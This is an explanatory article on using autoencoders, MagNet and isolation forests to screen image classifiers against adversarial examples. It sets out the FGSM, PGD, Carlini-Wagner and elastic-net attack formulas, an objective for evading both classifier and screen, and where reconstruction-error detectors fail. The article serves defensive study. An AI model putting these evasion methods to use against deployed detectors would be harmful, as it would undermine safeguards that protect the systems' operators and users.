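# Autoencoders, isolation forests and GAN discriminators as screens against adversarial examples

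## What adversarial examples are and how a screen is judged

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a trained classifier gives a wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known one. The image classifier GoogLeNet correctly classified a photograph of a panda, but after researchers added a faint pattern, it classified the result as a gibbon with high confidence. The two pictures look the same to a person.

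Attacks of this kind are older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces them to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004. It also lists attacks on speech recognition, video, malware detectors and network traffic. Most of the research uses images, partly because pixel values vary continuously and an attacker can apply gradient methods to them directly.

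One defence places a second model, the screen, beside the classifier. The screen is trained only on normal inputs. It scores how unusual each input is and rejects those past a threshold. Researchers have tried several kinds of model as screens. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input and rebuilds a copy of it; a bad copy suggests an unusual input. An isolation forest is a collection of random decision trees, in which unusual points take few splits to separate from the rest. A generative adversarial network (GAN) contains a discriminator, a network trained to tell real data from generated data, and a variant called the Wasserstein GAN has a critic instead. All of these screens rely on an adversarial example being unusual in a way that affects its score, which is far from obvious when the change is too faint for a person to notice.

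### How the attacks work

Nearly all the experiments use at least one of three attacks. All three need the classifier's gradients, so the attacker must have a copy of the classifier or something close to it.

The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for its correct label, $\theta$ for the classifier's parameters and $J$ for the loss, the quantity that training pushes down and that is large when the classifier is badly wrong. The attacker computes how the loss responds to each input value, keeps only the sign of the response, and takes one step:

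$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Every pixel moves up or down by ε, whichever direction raises the loss. The perturbation size ε is the largest change allowed to any single value. Papers give it either on a scale from 0 to 1 or in steps out of 255, because an ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. If the loss were a linear function of the input, no other change within the limit could raise it more. For a neural network, the step only approximates the change that raises the loss most, but it requires just one gradient computation.

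In 2014, with ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attack caused a simple softmax classifier to get 99.9% of the altered images wrong. A stronger maxout network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. An ε of 0.25 is about 64 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, which would be obvious on a photograph, but MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them after the change.

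Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the one large step with many small ones. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use, the attacker starts from a random point within ε of the original and repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes and $\Pi$ is a projection, which moves any point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. When the limit is ε per value, the projection is clipping. For example, if a pixel starts at 0.500, with ε = 8/255 and steps of 2/255, and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the pixel reaches its ceiling of 0.531 after four steps and stays there. The attacker recomputes the gradient at every step, so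 PGD can follow a curved loss, while FGSM uses a straight-line approximation.

PGD became the standard attack because of an experiment on how much its results depend on the random starting point. Mądry and colleagues took five images from two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each. The runs ended at many different points, but with nearly the same loss and no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they granted that PGD could miss a few isolated points with much higher loss. PGD requires extra computation because each step needs its own gradient, and according to *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023), the attacks by Mądry and colleagues used between 7 and 100 steps.

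The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), which takes its name from Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, approaches the problem from the other end. With FGSM and PGD the attacker fixes the size of the change and does as much damage as possible. With CW the attacker fixes the wrong answer, class $t$, and looks for the smallest change that produces it. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, write the problem as

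$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| + c\, g(x+\delta), \qquad g(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -k\Big)$$

where $\delta$ is the change and every value of $x+\delta$ must stay between 0 and 1. $Z$ stands for the logits, the raw class scores that the classifier later converts into probabilities. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 5 and the target class a logit of 3. Then $g$ is 2, and the minimiser can reduce it by raising the target's logit or lowering the other. Once the target takes the lead, $g$ would go negative, and $k$ sets how far. With $k = 0$ there is nothing to gain beyond a bare win. With $k = 10$ the attack continues until the target leads by 10, which yields a more confident mistake and usually needs a larger change. The constant $c$ balances the two terms: if it is too small the cheapest solution is a tiny change that fools nothing, so the attacker has to search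 for a suitable value.

CW also uses a change of variable. The attacker writes the altered image as $x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1)$ and adjusts $w$ freely, since the formula can only produce values between 0 and 1. Different versions of the attack measure the change by the number of values changed, the Euclidean length of the change, or the largest change to any single value. The Euclidean version has no ε, so its results are hard to compare with PGD results unless the paper also reports the lengths of the changes.

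### How big a small change is

A common choice for subtle attacks on colour images is ε = 8/255, about 0.031. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels by 32 pixels with three colour values each, 3,072 values in all. If an attacker moves every value by the full ε, the Euclidean length of the change is

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2} = \varepsilon\sqrt{n} = 0.0314 \times 55.4 \approx 1.74$$

The mean squared change per value is $\varepsilon^2$, or about 0.001. It does not depend on the number of values, whereas the $L_2$ norm of the same perturbation grows with the square root of that number.

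Neither number measures the effect on a classifier, which can grow faster than both. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average magnitude $m$ and the attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, the small contributions add up and shift the total by $\varepsilon m n$. The table gives this shift for ε = 8/255 and an illustrative $m$ of 0.01.

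| Image | Values | Euclidean length | Mean squared change | Shift in a linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28×28, grey | 784 | 0.88 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.001 | 0.96 |
| 224×224, colour | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.001 | 47.2 |

Random noise that moves each value up or down by ε, independently and with equal probability, has the same Euclidean length as the attack, 1.74 on the 32×32 image, and the same mean squared change, 0.001. But its contributions to the linear score mostly cancel. If every weight has magnitude 0.01, the noise typically shifts the score by $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, about 0.017, which is 55 times smaller than the attack's shift. A screen whose score depended only on how far an input had moved could not distinguish the attack from harmless noise of the same size.

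Goodfellow and colleagues also have experimental evidence that a perturbation's direction matters far more than its size. They trained a maxout network on digits with random ±ε noise added, and it still got 86.2% of FGSM examples wrong, hardly better than the 89.4% without noise. When they trained the same kind of network on FGSM examples, the error rate fell to 17.9%. Deep networks are not linear, however, and Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that classifiers rely on features that do not match human perception. The perturbation's size is calculated the same way under either explanation.

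### A second model beside the classifier

A screen scores the same input that the classifier receives, either just before the classifier runs or at the same time. The system releases the classifier's answer only if the score stays within a threshold. The classifier itself does not change, which is a large part of the appeal, because the main alternative, adversarial training, takes a lot of computation. Developers generate attacks throughout training and teach the classifier the correct labels for them. Mądry and colleagues found that this requires much larger networks, and their best CIFAR-10 model still classified only 46% of images correctly under their strongest attacks. Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on normal inputs.

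Depending on the application, the system can drop a rejected input, ask the user for another photograph, or pass the input to a person. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing web pages that sends inputs it marks as uncertain to security analysts. Among 4,600 such inputs, researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using anything like PGD, so the attacks tested in experiments don't always match those used in practice.

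A supervised detector trains on both normal inputs and adversarial examples and learns to separate them. It may learn only the features of the attacks it trained on, and so miss an attack that uses a different method or even different settings. The screens compared here are unsupervised, which means they don't need adversarial examples for training. Nobody has to guess in advance what an attack will look like, and in principle one screen can detect every kind. But these screens measure how unusual an input is, not whether it is adversarial, so a normal photograph taken in odd lighting may score high and an adversarial example may score low.

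How well these screens work depends largely on whether adversarial examples lie outside the region that normal data occupy. One explanation Wiyatno and colleagues give for why the attacks work is that they push an input off the "manifold" of natural inputs, the thin region of the space of possible images where real ones lie, and the classifier has no training there. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations*, NIST warns in its 2025 taxonomy that adversarial examples may come from the same distribution as the training data, which often makes them inherently hard to detect. Both views can hold, for different attacks. An input can also be off the manifold by a distance too short for a given screen to measure, which is why the figure of 0.001 per value matters.

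In NIST's current guidance, Vassilev and colleagues write that detecting adversarial examples is as difficult as building a defence against them. They leave detection off their list of mitigations that have held up, which includes adversarial training, randomized smoothing (classifying an input under random noise and taking the most likely answer) and formal verification (proving that no allowed change alters the answer). NIST (2026) released a new draft under the same title on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. The announcement describes the draft's focus as attacks on agentic systems (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and does not mention detecting adversarial examples.

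### Who is attacking

An uninformed attacker knows the classifier but not the screen. Such an attacker runs FGSM, PGD or CW against the classifier as usual, and whether the result also looks unusual to the screen is a matter of luck. An informed attacker knows both models and aims to pass both. If $s(x')$ is the screen's score, with higher meaning more unusual, one way to do this is to maximise

$$L(\theta, x', y) - \lambda\, s(x')$$

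over the allowed changes, where $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker puts on looking normal. The perturbation now has two jobs and the same ε for both, so the attack is harder. In practice informed attackers have beaten many detectors anyway.

Papers use different names for these attackers, which can mislead. Some papers on screens call the uninformed attacker "grey-box" and the informed one "white-box" or "adaptive". Aldahdooh and colleagues use white, grey and black box for what the attacker knows about the classifier, and a separate scale, from zero to perfect knowledge, for what the attacker knows about the screen. In their usage, a screen can score well against "white-box attacks" by people who don't know it exists. The first thing to check about any reported detection rate is therefore which of the two models the attacker knew.

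### Thresholds and detection scores

The defender needs a threshold to turn a score into a decision. Defenders usually set it by scoring normal inputs from outside the training set and picking the value that only a small share of them, say 5%, exceed. That share is the false positive rate, the proportion of normal inputs that the screen wrongly rejects. This procedure needs no adversarial examples, but it assumes that future normal inputs will resemble the ones used to set the threshold. If the operator switches to a different camera, for example, the same threshold may produce a different false positive rate.

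The detection rate is the share of adversarial examples past the threshold. It must be read alongside the false positive rate, the share of normal inputs past the threshold, because a screen that rejects every input detects every attack. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and the curve of one against the other shows the screen's performance at every threshold. Papers usually summarize this curve by the area under it, or AUROC, which equals the chance that a random adversarial input scores as more unusual than a random normal one. If four normal inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two adversarial ones score 2.5 and 5, the adversarial input scores higher in six of the eight possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a result below 0.5 means that the adversarial examples tended to score as more normal than the normal inputs.

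AUROC gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, and few people would run a screen that rejects half of all normal traffic. Some papers therefore report pAUC-0.2, the area under the same curve for false positive rates up to 0.2 only. If $D(f)$ is the detection rate at false positive rate $f$,

$$\text{pAUC-0.2} = \int_0^{0.2} D(f)\, df$$

A perfect screen has $D(f) = 1$ throughout, so its pAUC-0.2 is 0.2. A screen that guesses rejects normal and adversarial inputs at the same rate, so $D(f) = f$ and the area is a triangle of size $0.2^2/2 = 0.02$. Dividing pAUC-0.2 by 0.2 gives the average detection rate over the range. This average is easier to interpret, and it is 10% for a screen that guesses.

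Two screens can have the same AUROC but very different pAUC-0.2. One screen might score half of all attacks above every normal input but be unable to distinguish the other half from normal inputs. At a false positive rate of $f$, its detection rate would be $0.5 + 0.5f$, giving an AUROC of 0.75 and a pAUC-0.2 of 0.11. Another screen could be unable to distinguish attacks from the higher-scoring half of normal inputs. Its detection rate would be $2f$ until it reached 1, giving the same AUROC but a pAUC-0.2 of 0.04. At a false positive rate of 5%, the first screen would detect over half of the attacks and the second would detect a tenth.

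### When attacks are rare

None of these measures depends on how common attacks are, but the usefulness of a screen does. Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which 100 are attacks, and the screen catches 90% of attacks with a false positive rate of 5%. That would be an excellent result on most benchmarks. The screen catches 90 attacks but also rejects about 50,000 of the 999,900 legitimate inputs, so only about one rejected input in 557 is an attack.

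Experiments can hide this when the test set has as many adversarial inputs as normal ones. The same screen then looks very good, because about 95% of the inputs it rejects are adversarial, but only the mix of inputs has changed.

Whether 50,000 false alarms are tolerable depends on what the system does with them. If it asks for another photograph, one user in twenty is mildly inconvenienced. If an analyst spends a minute on each, finding 90 attacks takes more than 800 hours of work. The phishing analysts had a much easier task because one in every 46 inputs they received was adversarial. Vassilev and colleagues note that anomaly detection in security needs very low rates of both false positives and false negatives. In this example, with a false positive rate of 0.1% and the same detection rate, about one rejection in 12 would be an attack. For half of the rejections to be attacks, the false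 positive rate would have to drop to about 0.009%. At that level, a test set of 10,000 normal images would produce about one false positive, too few to measure the rate.

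## MagNet and the autoencoder's reconstruction error

The first half of an autoencoder, the encoder, turns an input image into a list of numbers called the code, and the second half, the decoder, turns the code back into a copy of the image. Copying would be trivial if every pixel could pass straight through, so developers usually make the code smaller than the input or restrict the network in some other way. The network then has to exploit regularities in its training data, such as the tendency of neighbouring pixels in a photograph to have similar colours.

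Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, built a screen on this idea, and researchers still compare new detectors with it.

### From copying error to a threshold

Write $\mathrm{ae}(x)$ for the copy that the autoencoder makes of an input $x$. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average squared error over $N$ normal images:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|x_i-\mathrm{ae}(x_i)\|_2^2$$

After training, the reconstruction error of a new input is $E(x)=\|x-\mathrm{ae}(x)\|_p$. With $p=1$ this is the sum of the absolute differences, and with $p=2$ it is the Euclidean distance, which is more sensitive to a few badly copied pixels. Meng and Chen used both on handwritten digits.

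A two-dimensional example shows why this error might measure distance from normal data. If all normal inputs were points on a curve drawn on a sheet of paper, an autoencoder could rebuild any of them from one number, the position along the curve. A one-number code has no room to also store how far a new point lies from the curve, so the autoencoder's copy lands on the curve, and the error is roughly the distance between the point and the curve. Meng and Chen assume that real images behave like this in many more dimensions, with adversarial examples lying off the curve.

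MagNet sets the threshold using 5,000 normal images held out of training. The target false positive rate is 0.1% for each detector on the MNIST digits and 0.5% for the reconstruction-error detector on the CIFAR-10 photographs. At 0.1%, the threshold depends on about five of the 5,000 digits, those the autoencoder reconstructs worst. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), which includes MagNet as a baseline, allows a much higher rate of 15%.

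### Two kinds of detector and a reformer

Meng and Chen knew that reconstruction error would be a weak signal when the copy was close to the input, so their second kind of detector runs the classifier on both and compares the two sets of class probabilities. A normal image and its copy should get nearly the same probabilities. If copying removes part of an adversarial perturbation, the probabilities can change a lot even though the two images hardly differ.

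The comparison uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With $P$ for the probabilities on the input, $Q$ for those on the copy and $M$ for the average of the two,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. But if the top class leads by 30 logits on the input and by 15 on the copy, its probability is within a millionth of 1 in both cases, so the divergence is almost zero even though the lead has halved. Meng and Chen fixed this by dividing all the logits by a constant, the temperature, before computing probabilities. With two classes and a temperature of 10, the same leads give probabilities of 95% and 82%.

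An input that passes every detector goes to the reformer, another autoencoder, and the classifier receives only the reformer's copy. The hope is that a perturbation too faint to detect will also be faint enough to remove, but removal is seldom complete. According to *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025), the later layers of a classifier can amplify the noise that an ordinary denoiser leaves behind.

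### The results of 2017

The main tests assumed an uninformed attacker, a setting Meng and Chen call a "blackbox" attack. On MNIST they used two reconstruction-error detectors and the reformer. On CIFAR-10, which was harder, they used one reconstruction-error detector, two divergence detectors (at temperatures of 10 and 40) and the reformer.

The attacks included DeepFool and an iterated form of FGSM, which is similar to PGD but without the random start. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary between classes. In the table, "alone" is the share of attacked images that the unprotected classifier got right. "MagNet" is the share that the detectors rejected or that the classifier got right after MagNet reformed them.

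| Attack | MNIST size | Alone | MagNet | CIFAR-10 size | Alone | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε = 0.005 | 96.8% | 100.0% | ε = 0.025 | 46.0% | 99.9% |
| FGSM | ε = 0.010 | 91.1% | 100.0% | ε = 0.050 | 40.5% | 100.0% |
| Iterated FGSM | ε = 0.005 | 95.2% | 100.0% | ε = 0.010 | 28.6% | 96.0% |
| Iterated FGSM | ε = 0.010 | 72.0% | 100.0% | ε = 0.025 | 11.1% | 99.9% |
| Iterated, Euclidean limit | 0.5 | 86.7% | 99.2% | 0.25 | 18.4% | 76.3% |
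| Iterated, Euclidean limit | 1.0 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 0.50 | 6.6% | 83.3% |
| DeepFool | – | 19.1% | 99.4% | – | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| CW, Euclidean length | – | 0.0% | 99.5% | – | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| CW, largest change | – | 0.0% | 99.8% | – | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| CW, number of values | – | 0.0% | 92.0% | – | 0.0% | 77.5% |

These were very good results for 2017, particularly against CW. MagNet lowered accuracy on normal images from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

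But some of the rows provide little evidence about MagNet. The FGSM attacks on MNIST were so weak that the classifier alone got more than 90% of the images right, and Goodfellow and colleagues had used an ε 25 times larger on the same digits. The "MagNet" columns also combine rejection with correction. An image that every detector misses counts as a success if the reformer repairs it, so the table does not show how many adversarial images the reconstruction error detects by itself.

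Meng and Chen measured the detectors and the reformer separately in one experiment, in which they raised the confidence setting $k$ of the CW attack on CIFAR-10 from 0 to 100. The reformer provided most of the defence at low confidence, when the changes to the images were small, and the detectors rejected the larger changes made at high confidence. Accuracy dipped at intermediate confidence, where the reformer had begun to fail and the detectors were not yet effective, but the combined accuracy stayed above 80% throughout.

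### Why a small perturbation passes

The mathematics is simplest for a linear autoencoder, one whose encoder and decoder only multiply and add. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) review the classical result that, if the code has $d$ numbers and training reaches the optimum, the network projects each input onto the $d$ directions in which the training data vary most. If $P$ is this projection and inputs are measured from the average training image, the copy of $x$ is $Px$ and the residual is $r=x-Px$.

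Now add a perturbation $\delta$ and split it into $\delta_{\text{in}}=P\delta$, the part inside the subspace, and $\delta_{\text{out}}=\delta-P\delta$, the part outside. The copy of $x+\delta$ is $Px+\delta_{\text{in}}$. Subtracting it from the input leaves $r+\delta_{\text{out}}$, so the squared error is

$$\|r+\delta_{\text{out}}\|^2=\|r\|^2+2\,r\cdot\delta_{\text{out}}+\|\delta_{\text{out}}\|^2$$

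The autoencoder faithfully copies the part of an adversarial perturbation that lies within the manifold it has learned. That part cancels when the output is subtracted from the input, so it adds nothing to the reconstruction error, however large it is and whatever effect it has on the classifier.

The outside part adds two terms to the reconstruction error, a cross term with $r$, which can be positive or negative, and its own squared length, $\|\delta_{\text{out}}\|^2$. If the attacker knows nothing of the autoencoder, the signs of $\delta_{\text{out}}$ have no particular relation to those of $r$, so the products in the cross term mostly cancel. The squared length that remains cannot exceed that of the whole perturbation, so an attack limited to ε adds at most about ε² per pixel value.

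How well reconstruction error separates attacked images from normal ones depends on how much the error varies among normal images. A photograph of a plane against clear sky is easy to reconstruct, and one of a frog in wet leaves is hard. The threshold has to be higher than the errors of nearly all normal frog photographs, so an attacked plane photograph can pass because its error is lower than that of an untouched frog photograph.

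The autoencoder in *Nowhere to Hide* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had a mean squared error of 0.00051 on normal CIFAR-10 images. The paper's CW perturbations had Euclidean lengths of 0.16 to 0.18, a mean squared change of about 0.00001 across an image's 3,072 values. Even if a perturbation fell entirely outside the subspace, it would raise the error of an average image by about 2%.

Their measurements also show that ε is a poor predictor of detectability. At ε = 0.1, FGSM perturbations had an average length of 5.4 and PGD perturbations 3.8, because PGD does not change every value by the full ε. The squared length, which matters for detection here, was half as large for PGD.

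### From 100% to 3%

Liu and colleagues open their paper by saying that MagNet detects 100% of FGSM images at ε = 32/255 but only 3% at ε = 16/255. They name no dataset there and cite the original MagNet paper, which has no such result. The figures match a re-test on CIFAR-10 by Aldahdooh and colleagues. Liu and colleagues reproduce the re-test's numbers for ε = 8/255 and 16/255 later in their comparison of detectors.

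The attacker in that re-test did not know about the detector. Aldahdooh and colleagues used two autoencoders and the sum of absolute errors, without the divergence detectors or the reformer, and they counted only images that had fooled the classifier. The false positive rate was 0.77%.

| ε, steps of 255 | Mean squared change | Euclidean length | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0010 | 1.7 | 0.72% |
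| 16 | 0.0039 | 3.5 | 3.11% |
| 32 | 0.0157 | 7.0 | 100.0% |

Doubling ε quadruples the squared change, which can take the detection rate from almost zero to 100%. Suppose that the threshold is a mean squared error of 0.012 (an invented figure, which would be lower for an autoencoder that made better copies) and that the whole perturbation falls outside the subspace. At ε = 32 the perturbation adds 0.0157, which exceeds the threshold by itself, so the screen rejects every attacked image. At ε = 16 it adds 0.0039, so the screen rejects only images whose own error was already above 0.0081, and few normal images are that hard to copy. At ε = 8 an image's own error must be above 0.011. Hardly any images have an error that high, apart from those the screen would have rejected without an attack, which is consistent with a detection rate no higher than the false positive rate.

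The actual detector used absolute errors, but the jump arises in much the same way. Suppose the copy is wrong by $|r|$ at some pixel value and the attack moves that value up or down by ε with equal probability. The average absolute error is then the larger of $|r|$ and ε, so the mean error over the image can't fall much below ε. Once ε exceeds the threshold, practically every image fails. If this explanation is right, the threshold in the re-test was between 16 and 32 steps.

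Aldahdooh and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of 5% but measured 0.77%, so their threshold was higher than they intended, and a lower one would have caught more than the 3%. They also point out that the reformer tends to repair images with small perturbations, which helps explain how the original paper could report 100% at ε = 0.05, about 13 steps. The 3% is a fair figure for reconstruction error used alone as a screen, but it is misleading for MagNet as a whole.

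### Other datasets and attacks

Aldahdooh and colleagues ran the same detector on four datasets, with 17 to 19 attacks on each. It caught an average of 79% of adversarial examples on MNIST, 40% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1.2% on Tiny ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 200 classes. The false positive rate was below 1% on all four. On Tiny ImageNet it was 0.9%, so the detector hardly did better there than rejecting images at random.

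Their PGD attacks with a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length provide the cleanest check on the projection argument. On MNIST, the detection rate rose from 11% at length 1 to 61% at length 1.5 and 93% at length 2. SVHN and CIFAR-10 images have the same number of values, so perturbations of equal length have equal mean squared change. Yet at length 0.5, the detector caught 25% of attacks on SVHN and 0.7% on CIFAR-10. The autoencoder can probably reconstruct house numbers on plain walls more accurately than animals and vehicles, which would allow a lower detection threshold on SVHN.

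Perturbation length does not fully explain the detection rates. On SVHN the detector caught 59% of PGD images with perturbations of length 1, but only 9% of FGSM images at ε = 8, whose perturbations are longer, at about 1.7. The share of a perturbation that falls outside what the autoencoder can copy must therefore differ between attacks. On CIFAR-10 the detector caught 57% of DeepFool images, although DeepFool is designed to find small perturbations and Liu and colleagues measured an average length of only 0.23 in their own DeepFool images. The projection argument does not explain this rate unless the DeepFool perturbations in the re-test were much larger.

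Cintas, Speakman and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks via Subset Scanning of Autoencoder Activations and Reconstruction Error*, tested a different autoencoder on far smaller perturbations. At ε = 0.01, under 3 brightness levels out of 255, the mean reconstruction error had an AUROC of 0.73 against FGSM on MNIST and 0.63 on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey images of clothes. Against DeepFool, the AUROCs were 0.57 and 0.48, close to guessing. They suggest that attacks on Fashion-MNIST were harder to detect because the autoencoder reconstructed normal clothing images less well, and a high error on normal images hides the attack.

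Part of the weakness comes from averaging the error over the whole image. Cintas and colleagues also compared the error at each pixel with the errors at the same pixel in 7,000 normal images, then searched for the group of pixels with the most unusual errors. This raised the AUROC against FGSM on MNIST from 0.73 to 0.98. An MNIST digit has a flat black background that the autoencoder should copy almost perfectly, so a small error there stands out when pixels are checked individually. On Fashion-MNIST the AUROC rose only slightly, to 0.67, and on CIFAR-10 the same method reached only 0.60, even with a much larger perturbation (ε = 0.1).

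They then applied the search to the activations inside the network. On Fashion-MNIST, against iterated FGSM, the AUROC fell from 0.96 at the first layer to 0.50 at the third convolutional layer of the encoder, where this method could no longer tell attacked images from normal ones. That is good for a reformer, which is supposed to discard the perturbation, but it suggests that a screen should not rely on the code alone.

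### Attacks that change fewer pixels

All of this concerns perturbations spread thinly over the image. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, tried perturbations concentrated in fewer pixels. Their attack, the elastic-net attack (EAD), extends CW by adding the sum of absolute changes to the quantity that the attacker minimises:

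$$\min_{x'}\; c\,f(x')+\|x'-x\|_2^2+\beta\,\|x'-x\|_1$$

Here $f$ is the term that rewards a wrong answer, and setting $\beta=0$ gives the CW attack. After every step, the algorithm resets any pixel value that has moved by $\beta$ or less to its original value and shrinks larger changes by $\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$, or about 25 on the 0–255 pixel scale, only strong changes remain.

The attacker was again uninformed. Lu and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset and counted an attack as successful if it passed the detectors and still fooled the classifier after reforming. CW succeeded on 10% of MNIST images and 52% of CIFAR-10 images, and EAD on 90% and 80%. These rates are for each attack's best confidence setting, usually 15 or 20, where the reformer has begun to fail but the detectors do not yet reliably catch the adversarial examples. An attacker with no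 feedback from the system would have to guess that setting, so the rates somewhat overstate how well both attacks would do.

Lu and colleagues also found that MagNet did much worse against CW than originally reported, particularly on CIFAR-10. They had the published settings, and Meng advised them on training, but they could not reproduce the 2017 results. All their tests use a MagNet that they trained themselves.

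The reason EAD does so well is less clear. Its changes were larger than CW's in Euclidean length, 2.8 against 1.5 on MNIST, so by the projection argument they should have been easier to detect. Lu and colleagues say EAD transfers better from the unprotected classifier to the protected one because it removes changes to unimportant pixels. The error measure may also matter. A change of Euclidean length 1 has an absolute sum of 1 if it is confined to one pixel and 28 if it is spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a digit, so a detector that sums absolute errors gets a much weaker signal from a concentrated change.

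Adding two divergence detectors on MNIST cut EAD's best success rate from 90% to 56%, but also lowered accuracy on normal digits from 99.1% to 97.8%. Lu and colleagues also widened the autoencoders from 3 filters per layer to 256, which allows more accurate copies. This helped against CW but raised EAD's best success rate to 94% on both datasets.

### Autoencoders that copy the perturbation too

An autoencoder that copies normal images better allows a lower threshold, which helps the screen, but it may also copy perturbations better. In the linear case, this trade-off can be calculated exactly. If the code keeps $d$ of $n$ dimensions, a perturbation in a random direction has on average a fraction $d/n$ of its squared length inside the subspace, where it adds no error. When $d=n$, the projection changes nothing, so every input, attacked or not, has an error of zero.

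MagNet's autoencoder for CIFAR-10 could have learned to copy its input, because it had three convolutional layers of 3 × 3 filters and none that shrank the image, so its inner layers held as many numbers as the input. To discourage copying, Meng and Chen added random noise of scale 0.025, about 6 on the 0–255 pixel scale, to the training images and trained the network to output the clean versions. This penalises copying, but it teaches the network to remove random noise rather than adversarial perturbations, which are not random.

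Other researchers call the same failure in anomaly detection the "identical shortcut", and Bouman and Heskes cite a reply that a small enough code prevents it. Their own experiments show that a small code has a different problem. They trained an autoencoder with a two-number code on the digits 4, 5 and 7, then decoded a point in the code space far from any training image. The resulting image looked like none of the three digits, yet its reconstruction error was 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-reconstructed normal digit. Such points always exist for a linear autoencoder, because any input in the subspace it learns has zero error, however far it is from the training data.

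The problem appeared in only some runs, depending on the random starting weights, the choice of digits and even the number of passes through the training data. A developer who tests only on normal images therefore cannot tell whether a given autoencoder has it. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for inputs that expose the problem before deployment, using PGD if the latent space is too large for a grid search. An attacker can run similar searches, and *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) shows that imperceptible changes can shift the reconstruction error.

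## An isolation forest filtering attacked video frames

An autoencoder has to learn what normal images look like before its copying error is useful. An isolation forest skips that step. It splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to isolate each point. Points far from the rest take fewer splits than points in a crowd. Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou introduced the method in 2008, and Xu, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection*, call it arguably the most popular anomaly detector. It is usually applied to tables of numbers with perhaps ten or thirty features per example, whereas a small colour photograph has 3,072.

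### From random splits to a score

To build one tree, the algorithm draws a random subsample of the training data. It picks one feature at random, such as the red value of one pixel, and then a random split value between that feature's smallest and largest values in the subsample. Points below the split go to the left branch and the rest go to the right. The algorithm keeps splitting each branch in the same way, with a new random feature and split value each time, until the branch holds a single point or reaches a height limit. In *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms*, a survey that Ting co-wrote, Cao, Xiang and colleagues (2024) give the recommended settings as 256 points per tree and 100 trees. The height limit is then $\log_2 256 = 8$ splits.

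Suppose four points have the values 0.10, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.90 on the chosen feature. A random split between 0.10 and 0.90 falls above 0.15 about 94% of the time, isolating the outlier in one split. The point at 0.12 needs at least two splits on this feature because it has neighbours on both sides. Lecture notes from the University of Bucharest reproduce an example from the 2008 paper in which a normal point took 12 splits to isolate and an anomaly took 4.

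The number of splits between the top of the tree and the place where a point ends up is its path length, $h(x)$. Some paths hit the height limit while several training points still share the branch. As Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018), in *Extended Isolation Forest*, set out, the algorithm then adds an estimate of the splits it would still have needed, $c(k)$ for $k$ remaining points, where

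$$c(n) = 2H(n-1) - \frac{2(n-1)}{n}, \qquad H(i) \approx \ln(i) + 0.5772$$

This is the average path length in a fully grown tree of $n$ points. A path that stops at depth 8 with ten points left therefore counts as just under 12. For a subsample of 256, $H(255)$ is about 6.118, so

$$c(256) \approx 12.237 - 1.992 \approx 10.24$$

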